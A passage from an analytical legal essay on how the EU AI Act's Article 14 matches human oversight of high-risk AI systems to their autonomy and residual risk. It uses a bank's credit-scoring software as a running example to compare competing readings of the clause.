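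The matrix combines probability and severity, as the Act's definition of risk does. But a high-risk system in the EU could not leave people out of the loop in the Singaporean sense, because Article 14 requires that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The treatment of autonomy is also different. In Singapore, a company assesses the risk and then decides how much the system may do by itself, so autonomy is a result of the assessment. In the commensurate clause, autonomy is one of the things that determine how much oversight is needed. (Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).)

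### The circularity problem

If autonomy means independence from human involvement, adding oversight reduces the autonomy that the oversight is supposed to match. Suppose the bank starts with the automatic version and decides that a system this autonomous needs a loan officer to approve every refusal. Once she does, the system is no longer very autonomous. If more autonomy calls for more oversight, the system now needs less oversight than before, perhaps so little that her approval is unnecessary. But if the bank then stops requiring her approval, the system becomes highly autonomous again.

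AESIA's guide presents models of oversight as levels of autonomy. Under the heading of governance, AESIA tells readers to choose a system's "level of autonomy" from three options: in command, in the loop and on the loop. It adds that the chosen level determines the level of human oversight, which is circular if taken literally, because the three options already describe oversight. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI applications, likewise includes "human-in-the-loop" in a four-level scale of autonomy.

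Simple arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose oversight runs from 0 to 10 and autonomy is 10 minus oversight. If the clause requires at least as much oversight as autonomy, a system with 2 units of oversight has 8 of autonomy and falls 6 short. Each unit of oversight the provider adds also lowers the requirement by one, so the system complies at 5. But every system complies at 5, whether it doses insulin or scores loan applicants, because the calculation includes nothing about the system itself.

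If more autonomy instead permits lighter oversight, the required oversight might be 10 minus autonomy. That always equals the amount of oversight already in place, so every arrangement would comply, even one with no oversight. The Act's other two factors, risk and context, would prevent that absurd result in practice. But autonomy would not help determine how much oversight is required, even though the clause lists it as a separate factor.

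The circularity is only partial, because human involvement is broader than oversight. An employee who types in an applicant's income is involved in the process without overseeing it. Building on Baum and Laux's distinction, one could also argue that a person makes a system less autonomous only if it needs their approval, not if they monitor it from outside. That would remove the circularity for monitoring but not for approval. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's guidelines, which count supervision as indirect human involvement.

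### Autonomy as designed and autonomy as used

One solution is to define a system's level of autonomy as what it is designed to be able to do without people, whether or not anyone watches it in practice. The words "designed to operate" in Article 3(1) and "capabilities" in recital 12 support this reading. Article 14(3) does too, because it requires the provider to identify oversight measures before sale, when the provider knows what it has built but not how each bank will use it.

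On this approach, assigning a loan officer to approve refusals is a response to the system's autonomy and does not reduce it, so the bank cannot use her presence to argue that the system does not need her oversight. If the software can be set either to advise or to refuse loans itself, its level of autonomy is that of the more independent setting, and the provider has to plan oversight for that setting.

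Oversight measures that the provider builds in still pose a difficulty. Suppose the software can send letters, but the provider has programmed it to wait for an officer's approval and the bank cannot change this. The approval step is an oversight measure, but it is also part of the design. If it counts towards the level of autonomy, the reasoning becomes circular again, because the level of autonomy is supposed to help determine which oversight measures are needed. To avoid this, one has to assess what the system could do without its oversight measures and only then decide which ones it needs. Article 14(2) of the Act treats risk in much the same way, since it refers to risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, meaning risks before oversight has reduced them.

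Feng and colleagues propose a test for agents that comes close to measuring designed autonomy. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If not, they let a user give approvals, then advice, and so on, until it succeeds. The least involvement it needs determines its level. Credit software that waits for an officer's approval would fail the first round, while software that could send the letter alone would pass, even if the bank's rules required a signature. So the test ignores measures that the deployer adds but counts those that the provider has built in. To solve the circularity problem, testers would have to switch off the built-in approval steps first.

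The other option is to judge autonomy by how much people actually do when a particular bank uses the system. This is closer to what applicants experience, and it exposes oversight that exists only on paper. Such oversight matters because, as Feng and colleagues argue, a level 4 agent and a level 5 agent carry similar risks if a user's simple approval is all that separates them.

The table compares the two approaches for four arrangements at the bank. "As designed" means before any oversight measures.

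| Arrangement | Autonomy as designed | Autonomy as used |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory version; the officer studies each file | Low | Low |
| Advisory version; the officer accepts every score unread | Low | High |
| Automatic version; the officer studies each refusal before it goes out | High | Low |
| Automatic version; nobody checks individual refusals | High | High |

In the second arrangement, the approach based on design does not capture that the software is in effect deciding by itself. In the third, the approach based on use is circular again, because the officer's work lowers the autonomy that made that work necessary. This circularity matters less once a system is running, because an authority can then check whether the people and the software together are working as they should. But it leaves the provider with no starting point for deciding what to build.

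Use also varies between banks and over time. Before sale, the provider can only predict how the system will be used, and it writes much of that prediction itself. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it, matters for both classification and compliance with the high-risk requirements. A provider could claim a low level of autonomy by stating that an officer will study every score. The draft partly addresses this problem, but only for classification. Under the draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's overall presentation promotes them. By analogy, a provider that advertises savings on staff could hardly rely on a promise that staff will read every file.

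Autonomy as designed fits the clause's wording better, provided that one assesses it before adding any oversight measures. This reading also keeps the factors in the clause distinct. The level of autonomy describes the system, and the context of use covers what people do with it, including the officer who accepts every score unread. If autonomy meant actual use, it would largely repeat the context of use. However, one can never tell from the level of autonomy alone whether a system has enough oversight, because the software in the last two arrangements is identical and only one of them has anyone checking the refusals.

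## The view that more autonomy calls for more oversight

The most intuitive reading of the commensurate clause is that the more a system does by itself, the more its overseers have to do. Griesel and Matschak come closest to stating this as a legal rule, writing in their commentary on the draft Act that oversight requirements "would have to increase as the degree of automation of the system increases". They do not argue for the rule, so one has to assemble the full case from several sources. The AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, 2026 guidance from Spain's data protection authority, describes how errors spread when software acts by itself. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, stresses that some harm is hard to undo. Article 14(2) states the aim of oversight.

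### The argument from missing checks

The argument's first premise is that the loan officer has a chance to stop a mistaken refusal when the bank's credit software only advises her, but nobody does when the software decides automatically.

Mistakes can also affect more people before anyone notices. Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications a day, and an update makes the model treat parental leave as unemployment, so that it wrongly refuses one applicant in a hundred. If complaints take two working weeks to reveal the pattern, the bank will have wrongly refused 1,000 people by then, whereas an officer who read the files might have noticed on the first morning.

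AI agents also have a problem that the AEPD calls compounding errors, in which accuracy falls as a task takes more steps. In its example, an agent sends a badly written query to a database, gets incomplete data back, treats the data as complete and then carries out the wrong tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without a mistake about 67% of the time. A person who checks the work halfway can stop an early mistake from affecting later steps.

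Some effects are also hard to reverse. The bank can reopen a wrongly refused mortgage application, but by then another buyer may have bought the house.

Under Article 14(2), oversight has the same aim for every high-risk system: to prevent or minimise risks. If a more autonomous system lacks a check that a less autonomous one has, and its errors do more damage before anyone notices, its overseers have to do more to achieve that aim.

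Invented figures show how demanding this can be. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 applicants a day, and officers using the advisory version would catch 60 of these mistakes, leaving 40 people harmed. To do equally well, a bank using the automatic version has to correct 60 refusals after they are issued. If 33 of the 100 refusals cause irreversible harm, reviewers have to correct 60 of the other 67, or about 90%. If more than 40 cause irreversible harm, later review cannot match the advisory version, and someone has to check the refusals before the letters go out.

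The weak point is the assumption that the officers would catch 60 mistakes in 100. If they hardly read the files and would catch only five, the automatic version needs very little extra oversight to make up for their absence. The bank could also reduce the harm with a more accurate model instead of more oversight, although the error rate would have to fall by 60% to make up for losing the officers' checks. Supporters of this reading can reply, citing recital 66, that accuracy does not replace oversight.

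### Support from regulators and commentators

In November 2026 the European Commission's chief scientific advisors and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want more rigorous testing, human oversight and effective safeguards wherever a deployment is "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse". The word "or" suggests that high autonomy alone is enough to justify this extra care, though oversight is only one part of it. They were also advising on how fast Europe should deploy AI, not interpreting Article 14.

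Guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, supports this view less directly than one summary of it suggests. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* summarises the guidance as meaning that greater autonomy increases the need for supervision and reversibility. The AEPD itself writes that oversight of agents becomes more complex, and that people accept a system's decisions less critically when it is highly autonomous. An organisation could respond to that with more oversight or with a different kind.

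According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, the Spanish guidance indicates that greater autonomy does not reduce legal responsibility. This is a weaker claim than that more autonomy calls for more oversight, since a bank can be fully responsible for software it oversees lightly. Inside Privacy also reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned in February 2026 that highly autonomous agents with broad access to other systems can create serious security and privacy risks. This warning supports the premise that autonomy can be dangerous, but not the conclusion that human oversight is the remedy.

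Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she judges effective oversight by the overseer's authority, their understanding of the system and their working environment. The standard is demanding, but the description doesn't link it to the level of autonomy, so it gives no reason to count her as a supporter of this view. She also warns against using a human in the loop as an excuse to weaken other safeguards.

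### More checks, stronger powers or better-qualified people

"More oversight" could mean more frequent checks, stronger powers for the overseer or more qualified overseers, and a bank can provide any of these without the others.

The most frequent form of checking is for a person to approve every output. A bank could instead check one refusal in ten, or hold back only unusual cases for review. The EU institutions' 2023 declaration on digital rights favours frequent checks. According to Griesel and Matschak, it envisages monitoring all outcomes that affect people's safety and fundamental rights. However, the declaration also refers to proportionate measures, and it is only a political commitment.

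*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, puts the most emphasis on stronger powers for overseers. It accepts higher autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time, and keep authority over high-consequence decisions. At the bank, an officer using the advisory version only needs to be able to disregard a score. Whoever oversees the automatic version must be able to stop the letters, find everyone the fault has already affected and reopen their applications, though they don't need to read every file to do this.

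A loan officer who knows about lending can spot one odd file, but someone needs to know some statistics and understand the model to notice that refusals have risen among applicants on parental leave. The AEPD warns that underqualified operators may trust a system because it appears to work, without objective evidence that it does. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes a similar concern from the European Parliament, which noted that using a human in the loop to correct errors "is not feasible in all cases" and called for meaningful oversight based on appropriate training.

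The case for more oversight is easiest to accept if "more" means stronger powers and better qualifications, because a system that acts by itself is harder to oversee. But people who think autonomy permits lighter oversight can also want a well-trained person who can stop the system. The two sides disagree about how often a person must check its decisions, for example whether a bank whose system decides automatically may check fewer individual refusals than a bank whose system only advises.

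### AESIA's recommendation

AESIA's guide of December 2025 gives the clearest official answer to that question. It is not legally binding, and the agency intends to update it to reflect the Digital Omnibus. For high-risk uses, the guide usually recommends a human in the loop who validates each action, "even if the volume of actions is high". It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, by which it means someone who reviews actions afterwards, because effects on fundamental rights may be difficult to reverse. It applies this advice to both of its worked examples, an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid.

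The words "usually" and "not particularly" in the guide leave room for exceptions. These are necessary because, as AESIA concedes, there are often too many actions for a person to intervene in every one. AESIA does not explain what a company in that position should do instead.

The recommendation also supports this reading less than it seems to. In its comments on Article 14(3), AESIA discusses how the provider and deployer share the work but does not interpret "commensurate". It prefers a human in the loop because the systems are high-risk and the harm may be irreversible, reasons that apply to many high-risk systems whatever their autonomy. In effect, it advises companies to keep autonomy low rather than to add oversight as autonomy rises. Still, both rest on the worry that an error may take effect before anyone can stop it.

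AESIA does address the risk that reviewers will stop paying attention. It wants the system to record both what the software proposed and what the person did, so a bank could calculate how often its officers depart from the software's recommendations. If an officer agreed with all 2,000 recommendations in a month, the model may have been excellent, or the officer may not have been reading them. The guide suggests distinguishing between these with a "forced error" mode, which produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment to see whether people catch them.

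### Five hundred hours a day

The main objection is that nobody can properly check everything a busy system does. If the bank makes 10,000 decisions a day and an officer needs three minutes to review each one, the reviews take 500 hours a day. That requires 72 full-time reviewers, each reviewing for seven hours. If the bank assigns only ten, they have about 25 seconds per file, which is hardly long enough to find a mistake, so the bank has a human in the loop but very little oversight. The Act has no staffing rule to prevent this, and Griesel and Matschak point out that it leaves unclear how many qualified people a deployer must assign.

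Baum and Laux argue that this kind of rubber-stamping provides no meaningful oversight, and that well-implemented monitoring from outside the process may protect people better. One employee who spends the day investigating unusual patterns could find the parental leave error while ten hurried reviewers keep approving wrong refusals.

More time might not solve the problem either. Leiden University reports that Fink thinks people are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of a system's outputs, although they can give those affected a proper hearing. Even a highly qualified reviewer may not be enough. *Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on courts that use high-risk decision support, considers judges who review each output and decide whether to follow it. It concludes that overseeing such systems is too big a task for these judges alone.

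One reply from supporters of more oversight is to limit the number of cases. Ten reviewers who take three minutes per file can check 1,400 cases a day, so the bank should let the software handle no more than that. This protects the quality of review, but applicants wait longer and the bank loses much of the speed it bought the software for. Griesel and Matschak raise this difficulty at the start of their commentary, saying it is unclear how an application designed to gain efficiency by making decisions autonomously could meet such intensive requirements.

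The bank could also sort its cases by what is at stake. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 daily decisions are mortgage refusals. Officers could review all of these in 50 hours and a 5% sample of the remaining 9,000 in another 22.5, which would require 11 reviewers instead of 72. This works only if the sorting is sound. If officers see only the cases where the model is unsure, they will miss those where it is confident but wrong. The software is also equally autonomous in both groups, so which cases people check depends on risk, not autonomy. This is probably the most practical reply, but accepting it means giving up much of the claim that oversight must rise with autonomy itself.

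Software could help with the checking. Lorenzo Cotino, the president of the AEPD, argued in May 2026 that AI will need greater human control but that supervision will have to be automated, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD warns in Madrid that AI demands more human control* (2026). A second program could screen all 10,000 decisions and pass the suspicious ones to an officer. It could not replace her, because Article 14 requires that natural persons can oversee the system effectively. Someone would also have to check that the screening works.

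The strictest reply is that a bank unable to review refusals properly should not automate them. Officers using the advisory version would still have to study every file, so the bank would save no time, but on this view it was never entitled to that saving. This position is persuasive where a mistake could do serious and irreversible harm, but it goes too far as a general interpretation of Article 14. Griesel and Matschak themselves conclude that a person does not seem to have to review an output before it takes effect. They also regret that lawmakers dropped Parliament's exception for human interference that would increase the risks, since some medical decisions require more speed or precision than a person can manage.

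## The view that more autonomy permits lighter oversight

The opposite reading of the commensurate clause, that a more autonomous system may have lighter oversight, also starts from the difficulty of checking every decision. Its main supporters are companies that want to automate and researchers who doubt that human reviewers prevent much harm.

### Less oversight or a different kind

"Lighter" oversight can mean less oversight or a different kind. Suppose ten employees spend a combined 70 hours a day approving the refusals that a bank's software proposes, and the bank then lets the software send them itself. The bank could reduce oversight by leaving one person to check the refusal rate each morning. Or it could keep all ten working the same 70 hours on different tasks, with some looking for unusual patterns, some deciding the cases the software sets aside, and some rereading past refusals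 and reopening the wrong ones.

The case for less oversight usually relies on the system being dependable, but a system's autonomy is not evidence that it is dependable. A bank can let a poor model send refusals by itself and restrict an excellent one to giving advice. A good record might justify both high autonomy and fewer checks, but high autonomy alone does not justify fewer checks.

The case for a different kind of oversight is based on autonomy. Once software acts without waiting for approval, people can still monitor it, handle exceptions and review its work periodically. This version of the argument doesn't cover how many hours that work takes.

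### What the text allows

Supporters can start from the Act's definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and sets no upper limit on autonomy for high-risk uses. In his In Principle article on oversight, the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło points to an exception in Article 5(1)(d), which bans certain predictions of criminal behaviour based on profiling but permits systems that support a human assessment. Removing the person there can make a lawful use illegal. Elsewhere a highly autonomous system is generally lawful, but a bank using one must still work out how much oversight it needs.

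The wording of Article 14(3) gives some further support. The measures must be commensurate with the system's level of autonomy, so the provider takes that level as given and fits the measures to it. The provision does not require the provider to lower the autonomy to make a preferred form of oversight possible. However, if no measure would make oversight of a particular design effective, paragraph 1 requires the provider to change the design.

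Neither argument shows that the amount of oversight may fall as autonomy rises. Wojdyło accepts monitoring in place of approval and thinks the amount of oversight may vary, but he expects autonomy to make monitoring more intensive. He suggests that people might check a system that poses small risks only at intervals, while one with far-reaching autonomy and significant effects could require constant real-time monitoring.

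### The inference from Article 14(5)

The best textual argument comes from the special rule on remote biometric identification. It runs as follows:

1. Article 14(5) expressly forbids deployers to act on a biometric match until people have confirmed it.
2. Article 14 has no such express rule for other high-risk systems.
3. If all high-risk systems needed human confirmation anyway, the express rule would be unnecessary.
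4. Therefore Article 14 does not require human confirmation for high-risk systems in general.

Step 3 is the weak point. In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14(5) requires the measures under paragraph 3 to ensure that, "in addition", nobody acts on an unconfirmed match, so this confirmation is added to whatever paragraph 3 already requires. Paragraph 3 may already require one person to confirm each output, with Article 14(5) adding only a second person and separate checks. That rule would then have a purpose even if every high-risk system needed human confirmation, and the inference would fail.

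That alternative depends on a general duty of confirmation by one person, and such a duty is hard to find. Paragraph 3 doesn't mention one, and paragraph 4 lists the ability to "reverse" an output and to interrupt the system, which would be much less useful if no output ever took effect without approval. The inference therefore still holds, but it shows only that there is no general duty. Paragraph 3 may still require confirmation for a particular system if nothing weaker would be commensurate with its risks. Wojdyło likewise concludes that the Act imposes no general human-in-the-loop duty, but that a human in the loop may be the only adequate arrangement in some cases.

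He also rejects extending the inference to claim that, because Article 14(5) expressly requires deployers to verify biometric matches, other deployers need not exercise oversight at all. Where the Act does not mention human confirmation, one can infer that confirmation is not always necessary, but not that oversight is optional.

Article 14(5) does not make autonomy a reason for lighter oversight either. It requires human confirmation based on the type of use, so it covers a biometric system that only suggests a match to an officer but not credit software that refuses loans by itself. One could infer that systems outside the rule may be monitored instead of having their outputs approved, but that would apply equally to systems with little autonomy.

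### When people are too slow or make results worse

Some systems act too fast for anyone to approve each action. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that meaningful control of AI agents depends more on technical infrastructure, such as anomaly detection and automated logging, than on human attention. This supports changing the kind of oversight rather than reducing it, because the same article warns that fast agents may place orders or execute transactions that nobody can undo, with no clear "safe state" to return to. Such agents can also act too fast for a person to stop them in time.

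Wojdyło warns against relaxing Article 14 to suit systems built to handle huge numbers of cases quickly. In his view, providers should adapt such systems to the law, and real oversight may require some loss of efficiency. He would allow people to review only selected cases after the fact if they can reverse the results. Otherwise, he thinks someone has to look at each case first.

SVDGV's *Exemplary application of the EU AI Act to medical device use cases* (2024), a letter from a German digital health association to the economics ministry, warns that interrupting some technical processes might also lead to unintended results and be a security risk in itself. One of its examples is Ada Health's symptom checker, which people use on their own phones, with no professional present to approve an assessment before they read it. Ada has other controls. The app stops if the answers suggest an emergency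 such as a heart attack, although the user can choose to continue, and the company tests each update of the underlying module on many clinical cases. The company asked whether Article 14 requires oversight of the system in general or of each use. If a professional had to approve each use, an app like this could hardly exist.

People who do have time to intervene may still make results worse. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, while doctors are right in 80%. Suppose there are 1,000 cases with two possible diagnoses each, and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's. They will disagree in 260 cases, and the system will be right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80. A doctor who overrides the system whenever they disagree lowers accuracy from 90% to 80%. If she corrects 40 of its mistakes but overrides more than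 40 of its correct answers, the overall result is still worse than the system's alone.

This is a good argument against letting doctors override freely, but Article 14 aims to prevent or minimise risks, which is not quite the same as improving accuracy. One override that prevents a death may be worth several that cause a needless second scan.

### Walter's proposal to test the overseers

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, the economist Walter (2023) proposed settling such questions by experiment. He criticised the Commission's draft of the AI Act for not considering that human supervisors make mistakes. That was too harsh, since the draft already mentioned automation bias, but he was right that the draft did not require proof that oversight works.

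Walter distinguishes between failing to correct bad advice and "correcting" good advice. For the first error, he cites research on British police who assumed that a facial recognition system identified suspects correctly three times as often as it did. This is a problem for Article 14(5), which relies on human confirmation for the same kind of technology. For the second, he cites a study of American judges who used software that predicts reoffending. If they had followed its recommendations, they would have jailed considerably fewer people with no loss of public safety.

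He does not conclude that lawmakers should abandon oversight. In another study he cites, people working with a real system overruled many of its mistaken recommendations. He would therefore require tests of oversight for every high-risk use, as part of the assessment before a system is sold. The simplest test compares outcomes with and without human oversight. If the credit software alone would decide 100 of 1,000 applications wrongly, and the officers correct 30 of those mistakes but introduce 45 new ones, oversight has raised the total to 115 and failed the test.

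A bank would find this hard to do. It learns whether borrowers repay, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot easily count wrongful refusals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes more broadly that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement such as effective oversight.

If people fail the test, better information might help. In an online experiment by Walter and two co-authors, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants notice the bias, but their decisions did not improve on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both bias detection and decisions. Walter expects feedback to work best when the algorithm, task, data and overseer stay the same. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, also proposes testing,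 for each high-risk use, whether people can follow good advice and correct bad advice.

In the controversial last step of his proposal, Walter wants the Act to include a mechanism that "limits or prohibits human oversight" if tests show that oversight fails to prevent harm or makes it worse. Lawmakers did not add one. Under the final text, a failed test would be evidence that people cannot oversee the system effectively. The provider could not simply remove human oversight and would have to find an arrangement that works or redesign the system.

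Walter's proposal is also weaker support for the view that more autonomy permits lighter oversight than it may seem. Nearly all his evidence is about people who receive recommendations, so it mostly shows that human approval can fail when a system has little autonomy. A bank could use it to question whether its loan officers' approval is an effective check, but not to conclude that software acting alone needs less oversight.

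### What industry has asked for

Insurers have made the clearest request for a different kind of oversight. Insurance Europe's *Response to EIOPA consultation paper on its Opinion on AI governance* (2025), sent to the EU's insurance supervisor, argues that a human on the loop at the level of the whole system is enough, and that requiring approval of every run would prevent automation. For low-risk applications, it proposes automated oversight, with people stepping in for "material decisions or anomalies". However, the supervisor's opinion covers only AI that is not high-risk. An insurer that uses AI to price life or health insurance for individuals, a high-risk use under Annex III, could not assume that the same arrangement satisfies Article 14.

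An earlier paper, ERT (2023), comes closer to the clause itself. ERT, a group of leaders of large European companies, recommended adapting the degree of oversight to the specific risks, the level of automation, and the context and intended use, "to avoid hindering automated processes". Parliament's amendment of the same month has almost the same wording, but without the stated purpose. It is unclear whether either text influenced the other. The similarity shows only that business leaders could want such a clause because they expected it to make oversight lighter. When Parliament approved the Act, MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) likewise welcomed oversight requirements that depend on context and are not "one-size-fits-all".

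Banks have sometimes argued that low autonomy, rather than high autonomy, justifies lighter rules. AFME, a European financial markets association, makes this case in *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, its response to the Commission's 2025 consultation. It wants the high-risk class to exclude models that merely provide output for a human assessment and static statistical models that show no autonomy. On oversight itself, AFME mainly asks how companies should prove that their staff have the necessary training, competence and authority.

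Other contributions from 2025 ask for clarity or change without taking a side on autonomy. The German internet industry association eco (2025) wants practical guidance on several duties, including oversight. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief drawing on interviews, reports that the oversight provisions were a recurring concern and that simplifying the rules will involve updating them. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) accepts part of the sceptics' case, warning that adding a person to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes, but it recommends structuring oversight carefully rather than reducing it.

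### Errors that nobody catches

The obvious objection is that lighter oversight relaxes control where errors are least likely to be caught. The Act treats autonomy as a possible source of danger. Article 7(2)(d) requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts, and whether a person can override it, when deciding whether to add a use to the high-risk list. The form that AFME answered reproduces this provision.

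This objection is very strong against simply reducing oversight. Replacing approval of each decision with monitoring is easier to defend, because monitoring can reveal errors that approval misses. The faulty update that treats parental leave as unemployment, for example, wrongly refuses 100 people a day. If 300 applicants a day are on parental leave and the bank normally refuses 60 of them, the fault raises that figure to 160. Chance would rarely move the normal figure by more than about 14. Someone tracking this group would therefore see the problem on the first day, while an officer reading one file at a time might see only a plausible refusal.

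But the bank has to be tracking that group, and some errors never show up in totals. If the software confuses one applicant with a bankrupt namesake, the refusal rate hardly changes, and the mistake will come to light only if someone checks the file or the applicant complains. Monitoring is therefore better at finding widespread faults, while approval is better at finding isolated ones if the reviewer has time to read the file. A bank that replaces approval with monitoring still needs a way to find isolated errors, such as a quick review of any refusal that an applicant disputes.

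Records of individual actions can help with this. *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a Commission forum, argues that companies should provide evidence of oversight for each action an AI agent takes, rather than for each model. People would not necessarily have to approve each action, since a log can let someone trace a harmful result to the step that caused it. ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025) reports that the computing society's European policy committee similarly recommends continuous and dynamic oversight.

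People who stop doing the work may also lose the ability to judge it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) suggests that a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may become worse at noticing what a draft has left out. This would weaken the monitors of an automatic system, but the lawyer reads every contract, so approving each output may not preserve the skill either. To maintain this skill, a bank could have its overseers regularly decide some applications before they see the software's answer.

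## The view that remaining risk decides how much oversight is needed

Under the last reading of the commensurate clause, a provider first estimates how much harm its system is still likely to do after testing and built-in limits, then adds enough oversight to reduce that harm to an acceptable level. Autonomy matters only if it changes the remaining harm or limits the kinds of oversight that can reduce it, so greater autonomy can call for either more or less oversight. The argument for this reading starts from how the Act treats risk in general.

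### Rules that follow risk

In *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights*, edited by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues (2025), the law professor Tobias Mahler distinguishes risk regulation, which is any attempt to control a risk, from risk-based regulation, in which the content and strictness of the rules depend on how risky the regulated activity seems. A law that requires yearly inspections of every lift is risk regulation. It becomes risk-based if it requires inspections every month for a hospital lift and every two years for a goods lift in a warehouse.

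Risk-based rules also serve proportionality, the principle in the EU Treaties that legislation must not go further than its aims require. Mahler (2022), in *Between risk management and proportionality*, argued that this was the main purpose of the risk classes in the 2021 draft. The draft defined AI so broadly that a single set of rules would have burdened much harmless software, and sorting systems by risk kept most of them outside those rules. If he is right, the classes mainly determine which systems the duties apply to and are of little help in deciding how strict the oversight of any one system should be.

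Critics also doubt that the classes track risk well. Mahler's chapter for Raue and colleagues cites Lilian Edwards, who regards the classes as political compromises without criteria that outsiders can review, and Martin Ebers, who denies that the Act is "truly risk-based", partly because it does not weigh the benefits of AI against its harms. Mahler himself finds a patchwork of strategies that use the idea of risk in different and sometimes inconsistent ways. So the label "risk-based" does not settle what "commensurate" means. Any reading has to be argued from particular provisions, which operate in two stages, first a yes-or-no classification and then adjustments for systems inside the high-risk class.

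### A reviewer does not remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, published on 19 May 2026, a system falls within Annex III if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so a provider cannot take credit software out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

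This seems to conflict with Article 6(3), which exempts some listed systems partly because of what people do. The table shows the four exemptions, with examples that the European Commission says could qualify.

| Exemption | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | They assess the case, and the system only organises material | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for |
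| Improving the result of completed human work | They finish the work before the system is applied to it | Flagging contradictions in a finished document |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | They decide first, and properly review any discrepancy before changing a decision | Comparing completed eligibility checks with earlier ones |
| Preparatory task | They assess the case afterwards, without a recommendation from the system | Listing the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim |

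The conflict mostly disappears when human involvement is treated as evidence of how much the system influences the decision. A system is exempt if it does not materially influence the decision. If an official has already decided, or will decide without a recommendation, that helps to show that the system plays a small part. Adding a reviewer to a system that plays a large part does not show this.

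The exemption for detecting patterns comes closest to treating human review as a safeguard in its own right, because the system's output may lead someone to revise a decision. The European Commission therefore expects the review to be "meaningful and comprehensive". The reviewer should consider the elements of the original assessment as well as the system's result, so accepting every flag without reopening the file would not be enough. The system should also give information about a discrepancy instead of only flagging it.

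The advisory version of the bank's credit software would not qualify for any exemption. It gives a specific evaluation of each applicant, which influences the decision too much to count as a preparatory task. It also profiles people, which alone rules out all four exemptions. Dividing the software into modules would not change this, because the draft treats modules that together influence a decision as one system. It also treats AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose as one system.

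None of this involves measuring risk. If a system meets one of the four conditions and does not profile people, the provider does not have to assess separately how much harm the system could do. Conversely, as LexBlog (2026) points out, there appears to be no general exemption for a listed system that is harmless. The high-risk class must therefore contain systems with very different risks, so duties can be matched to risk only after classification.

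The draft classification guidelines do not interpret Article 14's requirement that oversight be commensurate with risk, autonomy and context of use. The European Commission plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. Neither set will be binding, but *Jones Day's Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk (2026)* expects the classification guidelines to become a benchmark for the authorities that enforce the Act. The draft also supports one step in the argument from residual risk, because it does not let planned human review lower a system's risk class. If it did, a provider could use that review to escape the duty to provide oversight. The same logic suggests that under Article 14, too, a provider should assess the risk before counting any benefit from human oversight.

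### From acceptable risk to commensurate oversight

Four provisions adjust the requirements within the high-risk class. Under Article 8(1), a system must meet the requirements in light of its intended purpose and the "state of the art", which roughly means established good practice at the time. Teichmann infers in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the standard rises as technology improves. For example, some bias in a credit model may be tolerable only until there is a reliable way to remove it.

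Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as this is technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it adds controls where appropriate, and it must also give deployers the information they need. Article 14(2) then directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements, and Article 14(3) contains the commensurate clause. Read together, these provisions suggest the following procedure:

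1. The provider estimates the harm that could result from intended use and foreseeable misuse.
2. It reduces this harm through better design, testing and built-in limits.
3. It chooses oversight measures that match the risk still left.
4. It judges whether the risk left after oversight is acceptable. If it is not, the provider returns to step 2 or keeps the system off the market.

"Residual risk" can therefore mean the risk left before oversight or the risk left after it. The first determines how much overseers need to reduce the risk, and the second is used to check whether they have reduced it enough.

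The Act gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and its drafters disagreed about how to describe one. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) compares the drafts. The Commission's proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", a phrase from medical device law that the Commission had earlier interpreted as leaving no room for economic considerations. Certification bodies complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risks, and some consultants told their clients to keep cost calculations in a separate document. Parliament preferred risks to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible". The acceptability test in the final Article 9(5) kept "technically feasible" but left out "reasonably".

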